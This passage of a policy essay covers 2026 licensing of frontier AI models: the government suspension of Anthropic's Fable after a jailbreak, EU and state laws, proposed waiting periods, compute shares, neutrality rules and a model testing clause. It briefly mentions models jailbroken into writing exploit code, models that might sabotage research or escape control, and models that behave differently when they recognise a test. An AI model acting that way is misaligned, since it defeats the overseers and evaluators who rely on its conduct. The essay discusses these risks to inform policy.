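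Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards, and make it find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders could not weigh the government's case.

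Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos for certain trusted partners on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government more access to future models before release, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing capacity for testing. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation. The promises resemble license conditions, but no published rule required them or applied them to Anthropic's competitors.

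OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. The company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and Conner makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The program is formally voluntary, but the action against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request. OpenAI's decision two weeks later fits this account, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Conner accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, and objects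 mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company, by private letter, to get an export license for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about particular buyers of chips, but it had never used one to cut off all foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States.

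Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorized. But courts act only when someone sues. Anthropic complied and had its models back in 19 days, and EchoStar likewise sold its spectrum instead of challenging the FCC's threats in court.

The arrangement may also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

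### Duties in published laws

The European Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

American states mostly require disclosure. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require developers to have frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

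For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is $1 million in New York, and the maximum fine in Europe is $300 million. The New York fine might still deter late reporting, since reporting on time costs little. It would not deter a company from releasing a profitable model early.

### Testing, resident evaluators and a waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stricter duties for companies at or near the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to manage the risks. Stanton (2026) summarizes the proposal in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

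A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. The conditions would apply before release because a company can run a dangerous model for months before selling it, and rules that apply only at release would not cover that period.

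Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to bank supervisors. These evaluators can see internal messages and abandoned experiments that a company might leave out of a formal filing. The FCC usually had no such evaluators and relied on license holders' own reports. But evaluators who spend years beside the same colleagues may become reluctant to embarrass them, so a regulator should rotate the evaluators and pay them itself.

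The newest proposal is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work, and describes such steps as experiments.

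Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every six months. If its AI researchers had to wait 14 days before using each new model, they would work with the previous one for two weeks of every six months. With a 90-day wait, they would work with it about half the time. A regulator can check the dates easily, but "much stronger" needs a definition. Otherwise a company could train a series of slightly better models and claim that none of them triggered the wait.

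### Limits on AI research

The AI Futures Project proposes a longer delay, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every six months, its researchers would be one model behind the newest half the time and two behind the rest of the time. The public would normally get a model before the company's own researchers could use it. The delay would also give people more time to discover whether a model was likely to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

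The project's alternative is the split of compute described earlier, with 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A company could evade the 70 percent requirement by selling capacity to a friendly customer that would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

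The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding which research counts as safety research. A company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. However, researchers may avoid a company's best methods in experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The project suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent and raising it if the research proves useful.

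The project's preferred long-term rule is a direct limit on risk, with outside assessors estimating the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe. Its example is a maximum of 1 percent a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 percent.

The project chose the figure, which it acknowledges is enormously high, because it thinks a stricter national limit might let China overtake the United States.

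Unlike a fixed share of compute, such a limit would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But nobody can check the risk estimates against experience in time. A company would get through a year without a catastrophe 89 percent of the time at a monthly risk of 1 percent, and 99 percent of the time at 0.1 percent, so a safe year is little help in telling which estimate was right.

This uncertainty would let a hostile government use its assessors to punish a company. Compute shares carry a similar risk, because officials can still choose whose records to audit. The AI Futures Project sees no such risk because every company faces the same percentage, but this is too optimistic. Still, a company accused of using 8 percent of its compute for restricted research, instead of the allowed 5 percent, can at least defend itself with its logs.

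### Access for researchers and small users

A license could also require its holder to serve customers it might otherwise neglect. The June order takes a small step in this direction by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order does not set a price or an amount of access.

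A measurable condition might require each holder to offer 1 percent of its capacity to approved researchers at cost. A company with a million chips would have to provide 10,000 of them, or about 88 million chip-hours a year. That is roughly five times what India gave Sarvam AI over six months. The condition would also have to specify the kind of chip and the quality of service. Otherwise the holder could offer old chips at inconvenient times, much as a station could meet the three-hour guideline for children's television with weak programs.

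Access to models is harder to define than access to chips. A security researcher may need answers that Fable's filters block, so a duty to serve researchers can conflict with a duty to prevent misuse. The regulator would need to say who qualifies for fewer restrictions, and that choice can become political. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding its Democratic counterpart. Published criteria and a public list of recipients would make such favoritism much harder.

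### Political neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape their answers. A developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can satisfy part of this duty by disclosing the instructions they give a model and the results of their tests. A company that loses a contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for its model's removal.

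These are a customer's terms, and a company that dislikes them can sell to someone else. If neutrality were a condition of a compute license, a company that refused could lose its whole business. A buyer can reasonably want a neutral assistant for tax officials, but a licensing agency would be deciding what everyone else's assistant may say. As explained earlier, the *Red Lion* argument from scarce frequencies would give the agency little help in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any system that licenses them.

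Testers could measure part of a model's neutrality by asking it for the best cases for and against a carbon tax, then doing the same for 100 disputed policies. If the model refused 2 requests from one side and 30 from the other, the difference would be good evidence of bias. But someone has to choose the policies, and many political disputes include factual claims that are false. A model that treated both sides of such a dispute equally would be less truthful, so the order's two aims, neutrality and truthfulness, can conflict. The FCC had similar trouble deciding what counted as an opposing view on national security.

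The James Madison Institute warns that an administration can extract concessions when it vets models before release, and that conditions first imposed for the public good may end up restricting speech. Conner fears something similar from the 2026 framework but has no evidence that officials have made such demands. A duty to disclose a model's political instructions would inform customers without requiring officials to judge the model's answers.

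### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | Is it measurable? | Who checks? | Is the penalty usable? | Political leverage | Closest spectrum condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early government access | Yes, by date | Security agencies | Unclear; no published scale | High while the criteria are secret | FCC approval of license sales |
| Incident reports | Mostly, if the law defines an incident | Regulator, whistleblowers | Yes, modest fines | Low | Build-out certifications |
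| Outside testing before use | Yes, for published tests | Licensed evaluators | Yes, a delay or fine | Medium; high if officials can add tests | Approval of CBRS sensors |
| Resident evaluators | Access is; influence is not | Regulator | Yes, fines for withholding records | Medium, through the choice of evaluators | None close |
| Waiting period or older models only | Dates are; research use is partly | Resident evaluators | Yes, a longer wait | Low | Build-out deadlines |
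| Shares of compute | Yes, with reliable logs | Auditors | Yes, fines that grow with the shortfall | Low | Program percentages for radio |
| Limit on estimated risk | Poorly | Outside assessors | Only with agreement on the estimate | High | "Substantial service" |
| Access for researchers | Yes, if the rule fixes amount and quality | Regulator, rejected applicants | Yes, extra capacity owed | Medium, through the choice of users | Open access at 700 MHz |
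| Political neutrality | Only in part | Officials or their contractors | Dangerous to use | Very high | Fairness doctrine |

### A testing condition drafted badly and well

Suppose a lawmaker wants license holders to submit their models to outside tests before using or releasing them. A bad version might read:

> The holder shall ensure that its models are safe and consistent with the national interest, and shall submit them to any testing the Secretary considers appropriate. The Secretary may suspend this license for any failure to comply.

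The holder cannot tell what it must do or when it has done enough. The only penalty would shut down its business, so officials would probably ignore most violations and could save the threat for a company they disliked. A better version would be longer:

1. This condition applies to any model that exceeds a published score on the agency's capability tests. The holder must notify the agency within five days of learning that a model exceeds it.
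2. Before the holder releases the model or uses it for AI research, two evaluators must test it. The agency chooses them by lot from a public list. They test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a defended network unaided, or escape its operators' control. The agency publishes the pass marks and keeps the questions secret.
3. The evaluators report within 30 days of receiving full access. If they are late through no fault of the holder, the holder may proceed unless the agency issues an order under paragraph 4.
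4. The agency may block or withdraw a model only by a written order that identifies the test it failed. The order ends after 60 days unless the model fails again.
5. Late notice costs 0.01 percent of the holder's annual global revenue per day. Using or releasing a model that has not passed costs 1 percent, or 2 percent for a second violation within five years, plus all revenue from the model. The agency may suspend the license only for a third violation or for deliberately deceiving evaluators.
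6. The license lasts five years. The agency must renew it if the holder has taken every required test, paid its fines and committed no more than one violation of paragraph 2. It may not consider the political content of a model's answers or the holder's public statements.
7. The holder may appeal any order. Within ten days a court must decide whether a blocking order stays in force during the appeal. The holder does not pay a fine until the court has ruled.

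A company with $20 billion in revenue would owe $20 million for giving notice ten days late, and at least $200 million for releasing an untested model. The agency could impose the smaller fine without a crisis. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has also proposed penalties that are based on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The public score in paragraph 1 follows a suggestion from Tech Policy Press that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a screen that developers can use to see whether they face review. Evaluators chosen by lot have less reason to please the developer. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would instead have developers hire an evaluator, who would have a reason to be lenient if they wanted repeat business.

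The June withdrawal shows why the court needs a short deadline. It lasted 19 days, so a judgment after two months would have come too late to matter. Under paragraph 4, the Commerce Department would also have had to identify a failed test, and Anthropic could have challenged that finding with specific evidence.

Regulators face a difficult choice about whether to compare a model with what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with several large companies. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it. It makes little sense to withdraw a model for something that a dozen others can do, but if regulators judged every model against those already available, one careless release would lower the standard for everyone. Regulators should therefore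 set fixed standards for models to meet and use the comparison only to decide how urgently to act.

Even the better draft can fail, because companies will train their models to pass the test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The agency should replace its test questions often and check whether models that pass go on to cause serious incidents. The FCC did not check whether its owner-manager preference worked.

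### Whether licensing protects the leading firms

Critics say leading AI companies support licensing because it would keep competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can make AI more dangerous and that regulation should change companies' incentives, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework gave far more detail about overriding state laws than about its thresholds, measurements or assessors. A company that helps design the missing parts could shape them to suit its own methods.

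Compliance can also take a larger share of a newcomer's revenue. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on testing, while one with $100 million spends 10 percent. Exempting companies below a capability threshold helps them only until they approach the frontier and start to compete with the leaders. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei published the November outline. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the rules to hurt the company.

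Supporters can reply that without a cap on compute, one AI company passing its tests would not stop competitors from passing theirs. A waiting period that covers only models beyond the current frontier would also slow the leader most. Amodei concedes that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, and he wants binding rules because one company's defection could endanger the public.

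Newcomers were also exposed to official discretion in 2026, even though the law did not require licenses. The government restricted two of the largest developers, which had enough lawyers and contacts to negotiate with officials daily. A small company given the same order might have run out of money before it got an answer.

A regulator could solve the cost problem by funding all testing through a levy on license holders' revenue. At 0.1 percent, the large company in the example would pay $20 million a year and the small one $100,000, however many models each submitted. Lawmakers could also require the regulator to report how many new companies applied, how long each review took and how many applicants gave up.
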